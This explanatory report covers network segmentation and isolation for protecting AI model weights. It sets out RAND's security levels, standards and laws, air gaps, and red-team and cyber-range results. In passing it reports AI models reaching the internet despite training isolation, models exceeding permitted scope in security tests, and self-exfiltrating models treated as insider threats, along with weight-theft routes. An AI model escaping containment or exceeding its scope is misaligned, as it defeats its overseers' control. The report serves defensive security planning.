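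The limit also has to cover traffic unrelated to customers, such as server logs, backups and files that employees download for analysis. An exception for any one of these could allow enough traffic for someone to steal the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic said it still needed to reduce the exceptions to its security controls.

Limits on outgoing traffic also don't stop someone with physical access to the machine. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Amazon and Google, which host Anthropic's models in their data centres, could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. This is a critic's judgement, not a report of an attempt. Still, a company that runs its models on rented machines has to trust the data centre's owner, whatever limits it sets on outgoing traffic.

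## How much isolation do standards and laws ask for?

None of the laws discussed here requires an AI company to divide its network into zones. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity, and California requires large developers to publish their practices. The documents that describe networks in detail are voluntary, and the most specific ones come from a research organisation.

### Five levels of attacker

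RAND (2024) defined its five security levels for model weights (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should withstand. It also described a benchmark for each level, a set of measures that experts considered the minimum. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Strongest attacker it is meant for | Network measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
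| SL1 | One person with some skill, several days, $1,000 | A firewall that inspects application traffic, and encryption of weights on untrusted networks |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guests on a separate network, and remote access to weights only by VPN |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, or an insider | A few central weight stores on dedicated machines, and interfaces that make copying difficult |
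| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources, a year, $10 million | Physically separate weight storage, hardware limits on total output, and single-purpose hardware at every exit |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with a state's resources, years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that can run a model but can't release its weights |

RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" most of these attacks, but says only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable with existing technology.

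At SL3, a company can let its staff work with weights in three ways. It can offer only functions that its security team has checked for ways to extract the weights. It can let staff run any code on a server whose total output is capped, for example at 1% of the weights' size per year. Or it can give them a computer with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices. RAND also suggested a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. Researchers using all 50 accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model, which exceeds the 1% limit.

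The SL4 benchmark caps the data sent over every connection out of the protected area, including the one that carries customers' answers. The suggested cap is 5% of the weights' size per year, or 7 gigabytes for the example company's 140-gigabyte model. The company sends about 730 gigabytes of answers a year, over 100 times as much. Even compressed to 9% of their size, the answers would be more than nine times the cap. Under that cap, the company could not sell access to the model at close to its current scale.

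RAND called for more research on the right threshold. Its experts disagreed strongly about output limits in general. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

The SL5 cap is too loose for a small model. It allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, enough to remove the company's weights in under three months. Several people must approve every transfer, so the company would be relying on those reviewers more than on the cap.

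These benchmarks rest mainly on interviews with 32 experts, not on tests of finished systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions about defending against the most capable states ranged from the view that the SL3 measures are enough to the view that no system would ever be a serious obstacle. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted a standard for SL5.

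### Ideas are harder to confine than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed to reach a given language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who learns a new technique could therefore save years of work without copying any weights.

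A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its researchers have to discuss, write down and remember their ideas. A 2,000-word memo by a researcher at the example company describing a new training method takes up about 12 kilobytes. Someone could send it in a tenth of a second under a cap of 1 megabit per second, or read it over the researcher's shoulder on a train.

The new scale, ISL1 to ISL5, uses the same five classes of attacker and adds to the measures for protecting weights. At ISL2, researchers share sensitive work only with teams that need it. ISL3 is the first level to explicitly list network segmentation, for traffic across the network's edge and between internal machines. It also divides information into formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people. ISL4 includes air-gapped production networks, and at ISL5 the most sensitive work takes place only in isolated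 facilities, possibly with living quarters on site.

Internal AI tools can undermine these divisions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another. A firewall between the teams wouldn't prevent this if both can use the assistant. The company would need to give each team its own assistant or make the shared assistant check what each user is allowed to see.

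Experts in the study were most worried about people, including employees who reveal something in conversation or at a conference. They also rated some simple attacks, such as using exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs. Only one of the 20 participants in the study's workshop had expertise in AI research, which is a weakness because researchers would bear much of the burden of the stricter levels. The participants did disagree about whether the benefits justified that burden.

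### What official guidance recommends

The April 2024 guidance from the NSA, CISA and their partners recommends protecting the boundary between an AI system and the rest of an organisation's network, and configuring firewalls with allowlists. For both measures, it refers readers to a CISA goal called "Network Segmentation". The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that run AI systems developed by others, and told readers to adapt the measures to their own circumstances. The example company trains its own model, so it is outside the main audience, but most of the advice would still be useful to it.

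ENISA's 2021 report lists 37 security controls, and segmentation is not one of them. Sixteen are specific to machine learning, such as training a model on deliberately misleading examples. The general control closest to segmentation is to put machine-learning projects through a company's normal security process. An annex gives examples from ISO 27001/2 and NIST SP 800-53, including firewalls, reverse proxies and a regular review of connections to outside systems. A company that uses the list alone as a checklist could miss segmentation, but if it followed the references it would find controls on dividing networks in both standards.

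Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, developers "shall" create dedicated environments for developing and tuning models, with technical controls that keep them separate. ETSI based its European standard EN 304 223 on the code and kept its 13 principles. Both are voluntary, but a customer could make compliance with the standard a condition of a contract.

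NIST proposed a set of control overlays for AI systems in August 2025. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular kind of system. The proposal covered five use cases, including AI agents and AI development. Control SC-7 in the catalogue already covers segmentation, with or without the overlays. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, but it is voluntary for most private companies.

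### What the laws require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to exploit flaws to change how the systems behave. The article lists attacks such as data poisoning but does not mention network zones. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

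Under a separate part of the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. They can show compliance by signing and following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories name the attackers their security should withstand, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This minimum is close to the class of attacker in SL3. The code's listed measures include separating guest networks from the work network and limiting what interfaces with access to unreleased weights can output. Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

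California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that honestly described weak protections and kept to them would meet this part of the law.

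Both regimes use thresholds for the amount of computing used in training: 10²⁵ operations for the EU's presumption that a model is among the most capable, and 10²⁶ for California. A common estimate is six operations per weight for every token. If the example company trained its 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The model is below both thresholds, so the company probably has neither duty, even though its customers' records are as sensitive as a larger developer's.

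| Document | Networks | Kind of requirement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | Protected boundaries and firewall allowlists | Recommended controls | No |
| ENISA | Only through general standards | Recommended controls | No |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Separate development environments | Specific controls | No, unless a contract requires them |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Controlled boundaries and separate subnetworks | Specific controls | For US federal agencies |
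| AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned | Protection appropriate to the risk | Yes, from December 2027 |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Separate guest network, limited interfaces to weights | Protection against named attackers | No, but it is one way to meet a binding duty |
| SB 53 | Not mentioned | Disclosure, and following what is disclosed | Yes, for large developers |

### One company's answer

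OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, responds to SB 53 and the EU code. It lists encryption of weights, approval by several people, monitored and rate-limited access, and outside testing. Models run in sandboxes (isolated environments) "with restricted egress by default". OpenAI classes this measure under insider threats, and the EU code likewise treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider.

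The framework doesn't mention segmentation by name, but it refers to network controls and to certification under ISO 27001, which covers segmentation. It also doesn't state a RAND level or name the attackers that the measures should withstand. The document is a public summary, and the full version for EU regulators may be more specific.

An outsider can't judge from this description how strong the protection is, because the test environment from which the company's models reached the internet in July 2026 also had restricted egress.

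### Outcomes or controls

One reason to specify outcomes and let companies choose how to meet them is that networks differ widely. A rule that every connection between two machines must pass through an inspecting firewall might suit an office but would slow a training cluster far too much. Detailed rules also go out of date, and RAND warns that they can distract organisations from their particular needs.

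But without something more concrete, RAND argues, companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but theft of a dangerous model could harm many other people. Outcomes are also hard to verify, because an inspector can't hire 100 state hackers for a year to test whether a company has reached SL4. In an afternoon, though, the inspector can read the company's firewall rules and try a forbidden connection.

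Compliance with a rule that only requires network segmentation would be easy to check, but a network could comply and still be poorly protected. The smaller company's design A, for example, blocked almost every connection between zones but left a path to the stored weights. A better rule would require evidence that specific paths are closed. The SL4 benchmark includes such a test, in which a program inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. Regulators could require this test without specifying the equipment. A successful connection would prove that the boundary had failed, while repeated failures would be weaker evidence that it works, because an attacker may try routes that the program doesn't.

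## Can models be built and run without an internet connection?

A company can train a model and do much of its research without an internet connection, but it can't sell the model's answers to the public that way. Offline work is also slower and more expensive, and the company still has to bring in data and software. What else can enter or leave the network depends on whether the company has blocked a route, installed a one-way device or removed the connection.

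### Blocked routes, data diodes and air gaps

When a company blocks a route, cables still connect the protected machines to the outside, but a firewall refuses the traffic. Anthropic's default block on outgoing traffic from its computing clusters works this way. A block is cheap and easy to change, but a mistaken rule or a flaw in the firewall can reopen the route. Companies also tend to make exceptions for logs, logins and software updates.

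A data diode is a device that carries data in only one direction. A common design has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other. The receiving end has nothing that can send light back, so an intruder can't reverse the flow by changing software. NIST's control AC-4, which Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft standard for SL5, mentions one-way hardware as a way to enforce rules about where information may travel.

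Which way a diode should point depends on what it has to block. A diode that points into the example company's training cluster lets datasets in but gives a thief no way to send weights out through it. A diode that points outward suits a power station, which has to report its readings but should not accept commands from outside. It would be a mistake for a weight store, because a thief could send weights out through it as easily as the company sends logs.

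Ordinary file transfers rely on replies that tell the sender what went missing, and a diode can't carry replies. Suppose the company sends its 10-terabyte dataset through a diode as 10 million blocks of one megabyte, and one block in 10,000 gets lost. About 1,000 blocks will be missing. If the company sends everything twice and the losses are independent, the expected number missing from both copies is:

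10,000,000 × (1 / 10,000)² = 0.1

On a 10-gigabit link, the two passes take about four and a half hours.

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. People carry data and updates across the gap on disks, so an attacker can try to put something malicious on a disk or recruit the person who carries it. Air gaps have failed against capable states. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium plant whose control machines had no internet connection.

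| Arrangement | What keeps it closed | What still crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked route | Firewall software and rules | Whatever the rules allow, and the replies |
| Data diode pointing inward | Hardware | Data and updates, including any malicious content, but no replies |
| Air gap | No cable or radio link | People, disks and new equipment |

### The SL5 design

The SL5 draft places its weight enclaves, which have hardware limits on outgoing data, inside a larger air-gapped network called the SL5 network. The enclaves hold the systems that train a model, run it, adapt it or examine its internal workings.

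In the example company, the training cluster, the weight store and any inference servers for internal use would go into an enclave. The data store and the researchers' workstations would be in the wider SL5 network. The public interface, the web proxy and the programs that collect web pages would have to stay outside, on a separate network.

The enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't run commands interactively in a notebook there, as many do now. They have more freedom in the wider network. A model in the enclave can also write experiments that run on confined machines in the wider network, which keeps its untested code away from the weights.

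The physical rules would change daily work even more. Every machine with access to the SL5 network must be in a hardened area, with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against radio leaks and no wireless equipment. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The researcher who used a VPN from home would have to work in one of these areas instead.

An SL5 network may cover several sites, and each link between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, connected in series. If each device had a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 0.25%. The second device adds much less protection if both suppliers bought the same faulty chip. Cables between nearby buildings run through hardened, alarmed conduit.

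Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This version of the draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

### Training at more than one site

Each weight enclave has to fit in one facility, and large amounts of data can leave it only on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, could instead exchange their results once a day on disks.

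A courier carrying one 20-terabyte disk a day would move an average of 1.9 gigabits per second, but the sites would have to wait a day between exchanges. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 across three continents exchanged results about 31 times a day, and machines in a single cluster do so after every step. With a daily courier, each site would train for up to a day without the other's corrections to the model. Reinforcement learning may tolerate this better than other training because much of the computing goes into attempting tasks, but the attempts would come from an increasingly outdated copy of the model.

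Smaller updates might help. The method used for Covenant-72B reduced an update for the whole model to about 2 gigabytes, which would take 4.4 hours to leave an enclave at 1 megabit per second. Two sites could then exchange updates several times a day over the network. But a leading model would probably be much larger, and the link would have to be safe.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether models can be built and run without an internet connection. They ask whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several approved encryption devices in series. If none can, the requirement to use physical media could rule out training at distant sites. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, which matters more when a system relies on couriers.

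### Screening what comes in

An air gap does not protect against false or malicious training data that the company imports itself. Under the SL5 draft, all outside data first goes into a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated programs scan it for poisoned training data, hidden instructions and other content designed to mislead a model. They must check text, images, sound, video and code, regardless of how the company plans to use the data. Data that passes can enter the internal systems, and anything suspicious stays in quarantine until a person reviews it.

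Reviewing every flagged page in the example company's 10-terabyte dataset could be a lot of work. At 100 kilobytes per web page, the dataset has 100 million pages. If the screening program flags one in a thousand and a reviewer spends a minute on each, the review takes 1,667 hours, or almost 42 working weeks. The draft allows companies to review a sample instead.

But reviewers only see what the program flags. Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection as an unsolved research problem and say the best current methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They require the staging area anyway, along with investment in better detection. The staging area still helps against ordinary malware and gives the company a record of what it let in. Until researchers develop reliable detection, it may do little against a state that plants a subtle pattern in public web pages.

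### OpenAI's objection to the word

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) argued that "airgap" is "an underspecified term" that hides the compromises involved in protecting connected services. The company contrasted model weights with the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to issue certificates for encrypted web traffic, which can be kept offline. Almost all of the benefit of weights comes from using them online, because customers and researchers training new models have to reach the machines that hold them.

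OpenAI preferred "flexible network isolation", which lets an AI system work while separated from the internet and other untrusted networks. Administrators' networks would need similar protection, because someone always has to manage the machines. The company accepted that isolation wouldn't suit internet-facing tools.

The complaint about the word "air-gapped" is fair, since even the SL5 draft uses it for a network whose sites exchange encrypted traffic over long-distance lines. The argument about online use is strong for customers but weaker for research, because researchers need access to the machines that hold the weights, but those machines don't need internet access. OpenAI had already moved some proprietary technology onto offline computers, according to Dataconomy, which cites the Financial Times.

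### OpenAI's redesign in 2026

In July and September 2026, OpenAI's models reached outside systems despite the isolation the company had in place. In August, OpenAI announced new controls designed to stop a single compromised job or supporting service from opening a way, on its own, to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of permanent access rights.

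The example company's network doesn't yet meet that requirement, because a single flaw in its package mirror could connect the cluster to outside sites. The company could run two mirrors with a data diode between them. The outer one would download software and send it through the diode to the inner one, which would serve the cluster. An attacker who took over the inner mirror would still have no route out. The inner mirror would need to check signatures, though, because someone who took over the outer one could send in malicious software.

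On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment for training and evaluating its most advanced models. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the models now use a stored version of the web instead of the live internet. OpenAI saves real web pages and builds a search index for them, so a model can practise searching and browsing. 虎嗅网's Chinese article *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) adds that all reinforcement learning on these models works this way.

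The training systems still need some outside connections for measurements, logs and authentication, so they are not air-gapped. OpenAI relies on several layers of blocked routes. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also had teams of its own agents attack the new boundaries and that they found holes, which OpenAI says it has repaired. Testing with strong models is sensible because the company's own models are part of the threat. The SL5 draft, like the EU code, counts such models among the insider threats, but this version of the draft has no measures specifically for them.

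OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Only research happens in the isolated environment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, gives OpenAI's reasons for the stricter rules during research. The models may not have finished their safety training, may work in very large groups (10,000 agents in one mathematics project), and take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

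OpenAI also monitors its frontier models throughout research and automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, the monitors detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. Isolation needs a fast way to stop a job because a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 1.1 terabytes in that time, compared with 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, although the September connection was much more limited.

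### What offline work costs

The changes brought what OpenAI called "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. After the July incident, it paused using its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with possible internet access. Staff examined each job before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI gave safety research priority. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, while smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

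OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. If the example company had to leave its 1,024 processors idle for those 11 days, it would waste between $811,000 and $1.1 million, based on the rental price of $3 to $4 an hour per processor that Lumelsky and Elbaz give. OpenAI's costs were presumably far higher, but some came from changing the system quickly after an incident. A company that designs its clusters for offline work from the start should avoid some of these costs.

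Security updates also arrive later. If the example company imports software once a week and checks it for three days, a fix reaches the cluster 3 to 10 days after it is published. That could be too slow for a public gateway such as LiteLLM. The delay is less dangerous on an offline cluster because outside attackers can't contact it directly, but a malicious file or a model already inside could still exploit the unpatched flaw.

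Stored web pages go out of date. If a company replaces its copy once a month, the pages are about two weeks old on average. That hardly matters when a model practises finding facts about history, but the model can't use them to practise following today's news. Stored pages also can't process an order or show live prices. Developers can provide some of these functions with working copies of websites, as the agent test WebArena does, but they have to build each copy.

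A stored copy of the web also lets researchers compare two versions of a model fairly, because both get the same pages. If a saved page contains planted instructions, the agent may follow them, but it can't send anything to the attacker's website.

Security tests are less realistic without internet access. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI, the institute wanted them to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Testers can instead work offline by loading common tools in advance and building a larger imitation network. They may then underestimate a model that is good at finding new tools, but a mistake is less likely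 to affect an outsider.

| Work | Can it run offline? | What it needs or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a fixed dataset | Yes | Imported data and software |
| Practising web tasks | Mostly | Stored pages and copies of websites |
| Experiments and studies of a model's internal workings | Mostly | Researchers at a connected secure site |
| Security tests | Often | Some realism |
| Collecting new web data | No | A separate connected zone |
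| Staff use of models with web tools | No | Live websites |
| Answering the public | No | A path for every question and answer |

A company can let its staff query a model entirely inside a closed network, as planned in the SL5 draft. But OpenAI gives models at its internal deployment stage access to the internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure, because it wants to see how they behave in real work. At that stage, it relies more on the model's training, automated checks and monitoring than on isolation.

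A company that serves the public can keep its inference servers off the internet and let only questions and answers through a gateway, but that is still a narrow connection, not an air gap. It can also train a model offline and copy it to the public servers for release. If the example company released every model immediately, the air gap would protect its weights only during training, because a thief could wait for the connected copy. Thiergart and colleagues consider a different company, one close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more for internal work than for sales to customers. Such a company could keep that model offline for as long as it was valuable.

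## How well does segmentation hold once an attacker is inside?

In published tests, attackers who got into a network usually got past its internal boundaries too, often through gaps the owners had left open. A few boundaries held. The most realistic evidence comes from red teams, security testers who attack an organisation with permission. They tested ordinary corporate and government networks, so applying their results to training clusters and weight stores takes some judgement.

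### What red teams found

CISA tests the security of US government agencies and other organisations that ask, and publishes some of the results. Its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes a three-month test of a critical infrastructure organisation, a category that includes power and water companies. CISA's team got in through a tool that an earlier security tester had left on a public web server. The zone for public-facing machines wasn't properly separated from the internal network, so the team could move inward. About two weeks after getting in, the team took over a server that manages logins for the organisation's Windows computers, which gave it access to all of them.

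The organisation's contacts later gave the team four network ranges as targets. The team reached three but found no path to the fourth, which held industrial equipment. It also took over administrators' workstations, hoping that someone would connect one to an isolated network, but received no signal from such a network after waiting several weeks.

This is the clearest case of a boundary that held, though it did not hold completely. The team opened a control screen for the equipment from the workstation of an employee who had access, but it ran out of time before it could do more and never found a way to take over the equipment itself. At the example company, an attacker on a researcher's laptop could similarly use any connection the researcher is allowed to use.

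Elsewhere in the same organisation, separate address ranges gave little protection because the team could reach six sensitive systems in six different ranges from one management server. The example company's management zone poses the same danger.

In July 2024, CISA reported on a test of a large federal agency in which its team imitated state hackers. The team took over a whole group of servers running the Solaris operating system, but could not get from there into the agency's Windows computers because it had no Windows passwords. The network did not block it, since the agency's internal servers could reach almost any other machine. The team later got into the Windows computers through a phishing email, found administrators' passwords there, and confirmed that it could have used them to cross from the Solaris servers. The most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra restrictions on who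 could connect. The team also got into another government organisation through a trust relationship between the two networks.

An earlier test, in 2022, ended similarly. CISA (2023) described the target as a large organisation with a mature approach to security. The team moved between the organisation's sites, but requests for a second login factor kept it out of one sensitive system. According to CISA, the team had a workable plan to get into another but ran out of time.

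The defenders' performance varied widely. At the critical infrastructure organisation, they analysed records of connections between machines and noticed someone using a powerful key at unusual times. They removed the team from all but four machines, but they began this search only after CISA had told them about the flaw in their web server. At the federal agency, nobody was actively investigating the team's activity five months into the test. A fault had caused the team's software to send 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon without raising an alarm. The example company's 140-gigabyte model would be about that size after sixteenfold compression.

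Other assessments found similar problems. In October 2023 the NSA and CISA drew on many such assessments to list ten common misconfigurations, including a lack of network segmentation. But three reports can't show how often boundaries fail, and CISA may prefer to publish the most instructive tests. The teams also had no unsegmented copy of each network to attack for comparison, so nobody knows how much segmentation slowed them.

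### What modelling adds

Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, modelled a network as two graphs, one of the connections between machines and one of the attacks that could follow. They calculated the network's exposure and its resistance to an attacker with a particular goal, before and after microsegmentation. The measures improved by 60 to 90%.

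That result describes possible routes, not attacks anyone carried out. It has the same weakness as the count for the 60-machine company, where one short chain of permitted connections could still lead to the weights.

A small calculation shows another problem. Suppose an attacker has to cross three boundaries to reach the example company's weight store and has a 50% chance at each. If the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the attacker steals an administrator's login that works at all three:

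0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³ = 30%

Adding a fourth boundary that accepts the same login lowers the figure only to 25%. Keeping three boundaries but halving the chance of losing the login lowers it to 21%. These percentages are invented, but the management server that opened six ranges is a real example of such a shared weakness.

There appears to be no published controlled experiment on a machine-learning network, in which researchers attacked the same cluster with and without zones.

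### AI models against simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported the first success on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. It then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

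The hardest is Zero Energy. Its designers considered likely threats, had the security design reviewed and did not deliberately plant a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

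| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never finished, 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are a strong result, though the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. The median cost per run for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so RAND's weakest class of attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could pay for five.

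That amateur could not have repeated the test with the public version of the model, because AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to make it refuse such requests. Attackers may eventually get similar abilities from open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove. In 2025, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and it has since measured narrower gaps. It cautions that these measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in hacking skill.

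A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which may have made the early steps easier. The network had no active defenders. In July 2026, AISI listed this as a general limitation of its ranges, along with the lack of defensive tools and of any penalty for setting off alerts.

The missing defenders matter a lot for judging segmentation, because much of the value of a boundary is that it forces an attacker to make noise. Suppose an attacker tries 100 forbidden connections before finding a permitted route, and defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each one. The chance of going unnoticed is:

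0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13%

In a range without defenders, the attacker can keep trying without risk. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include active defenders, partly because models may soon solve every range made up of passive, vulnerable machines.

The Zero Energy result shows that a careful design review can miss routes that a current model will find. It doesn't show how much the network's internal boundaries slowed the models, because AISI compared three models on one network rather than comparing segmented and flat versions of the network. Twelve runs against each version would now cost only about $4,000 at the median price, not counting the work of building them.

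Attacks on real companies look less advanced so far. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but none exploited a new kind of weakness. Organisations with known gaps are therefore probably in the most danger, and CISA's teams also got through using known gaps.

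### Should location count for anything?

Supporters of zero trust would say the red-team results show the danger of trusting users because of their network location. An attacker who takes over an employee's laptop has the same network location as the employee, so a service that accepts anyone on the internal network will also accept the attacker.

Google described an early zero-trust system, BeyondCorp, in 2014. Its access proxy decides whether to allow each request based on who the user is and whether the company manages the device, even for employees in the office. NIST's general design, SP 800-207 (2020), has one component that decides whether to allow each request and another that enforces the decision in front of the resource.

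The federal agency's test supports this view, because the network let the team connect from the Solaris servers to the Windows computers, and the team failed to get in only because it lacked the passwords. In the 2022 test, the team crossed several sites before a second login factor kept it out of a sensitive system.

But attackers can also defeat login checks. The team at the federal agency eventually copied the credentials for the entire Windows domain, so an access system that relied on those accounts would have accepted the team as any employee, including an administrator. The team at the critical infrastructure organisation had similar control over Windows accounts, yet it couldn't reach the industrial network because it found no path to it. That is a good reason to keep boundaries around the most valuable machines, even in a company that checks every request.

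Another reason to segment machine-learning systems is that PyTorch's distributed features and most RDMA traffic have no login that a zero-trust system could check. Until the tools change, the example company has to keep unauthorized users out of its cluster's network.

A boundary is meant to contain an attacker who has taken over accounts, but those same accounts may also control the boundary. The team at the federal agency changed firewall rules on one of the servers it controlled, and the agency's monitoring didn't detect the change. The example company should therefore manage its firewalls with accounts outside its main login system, from machines that nobody uses for email.

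The two approaches overlap. SP 800-207 lists microsegmentation as one way to build a zero-trust network, and in July 2025 CISA published guidance on planning it, *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust*. CISA recommends working in phases, in which an organisation picks the resources to protect, finds out what they depend on, decides on the rules and then deploys them. The organisation doesn't have to redesign the whole network first.

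The example company could start with the weight store by recording every connection to it for a month, to find any backup programs or maintenance scripts that nobody had listed. It could then accept only connections that come from a machine in the training cluster and carry a certificate for an approved job. This would block someone using a stolen certificate from outside the cluster, as well as an intruder inside the cluster without a certificate. An intruder on the machine that runs an approved job would still pass both checks, so each certificate should work only for that job's own checkpoints and expire when the job ends.

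### Why boundaries decay

A company's firewall rules seldom match its plan three years later, even if they did on the first day. The CISA reports contain several examples of how this happens.

**Exceptions** often start with a good reason. The critical infrastructure organisation had weakened a default protection on its shared file storage to keep a few old systems working, so control of one web server let the team read files belonging to hundreds of users. Security staff had also warned managers, who accepted the risk, about the server's outdated software. The staff later put a web application firewall in front of the server but left the firewall in monitoring mode, which records attacks without blocking them. The example company could easily make the same mistake with its month of recording, so it should set a date for enforcing the rules.

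**Shared services** connect zones that are otherwise separate. Most of the organisation's Linux servers had no direct internet access, but they could all reach the internet through an internal web proxy, which the red team could also use. At the federal agency, most machines could connect to broad ranges of addresses in Amazon's cloud, where anyone can rent a server. OpenAI's package mirror was also a shared service, which helps explain why the company removed some shared services in its 2026 redesign.

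**Stolen credentials** let an attacker use connections that the network rules permit. The team at the critical infrastructure organisation initially collected 61 private login keys, and two of the accounts it obtained had full control of hundreds of servers. At the federal agency, two powerful accounts had passwords unchanged for more than eight years. The network rules may have been correct in such cases, but they let an attacker do whatever the accounts' owners could do. Attackers can also get credentials from the boundary itself, for example by breaking into a VPN gateway.

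**Forgotten rules** build up without anyone deciding to weaken the network. Suppose the example company's engineers add two temporary firewall rules a month and forget to remove a quarter of them. After three years, the firewall has 18 leftover rules, more than the 16 rows in the company's flow table that permit traffic. If every temporary rule expired automatically after 90 days, the firewall would have about six temporary rules at any time.

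Mistakes can remove a boundary altogether. The staff who ran the federal agency's Solaris servers discovered during the test that someone had accidentally misconfigured or disabled several firewalls. Nobody had noticed, because a missing firewall doesn't interrupt work and prompt complaints the way an overly strict one does.

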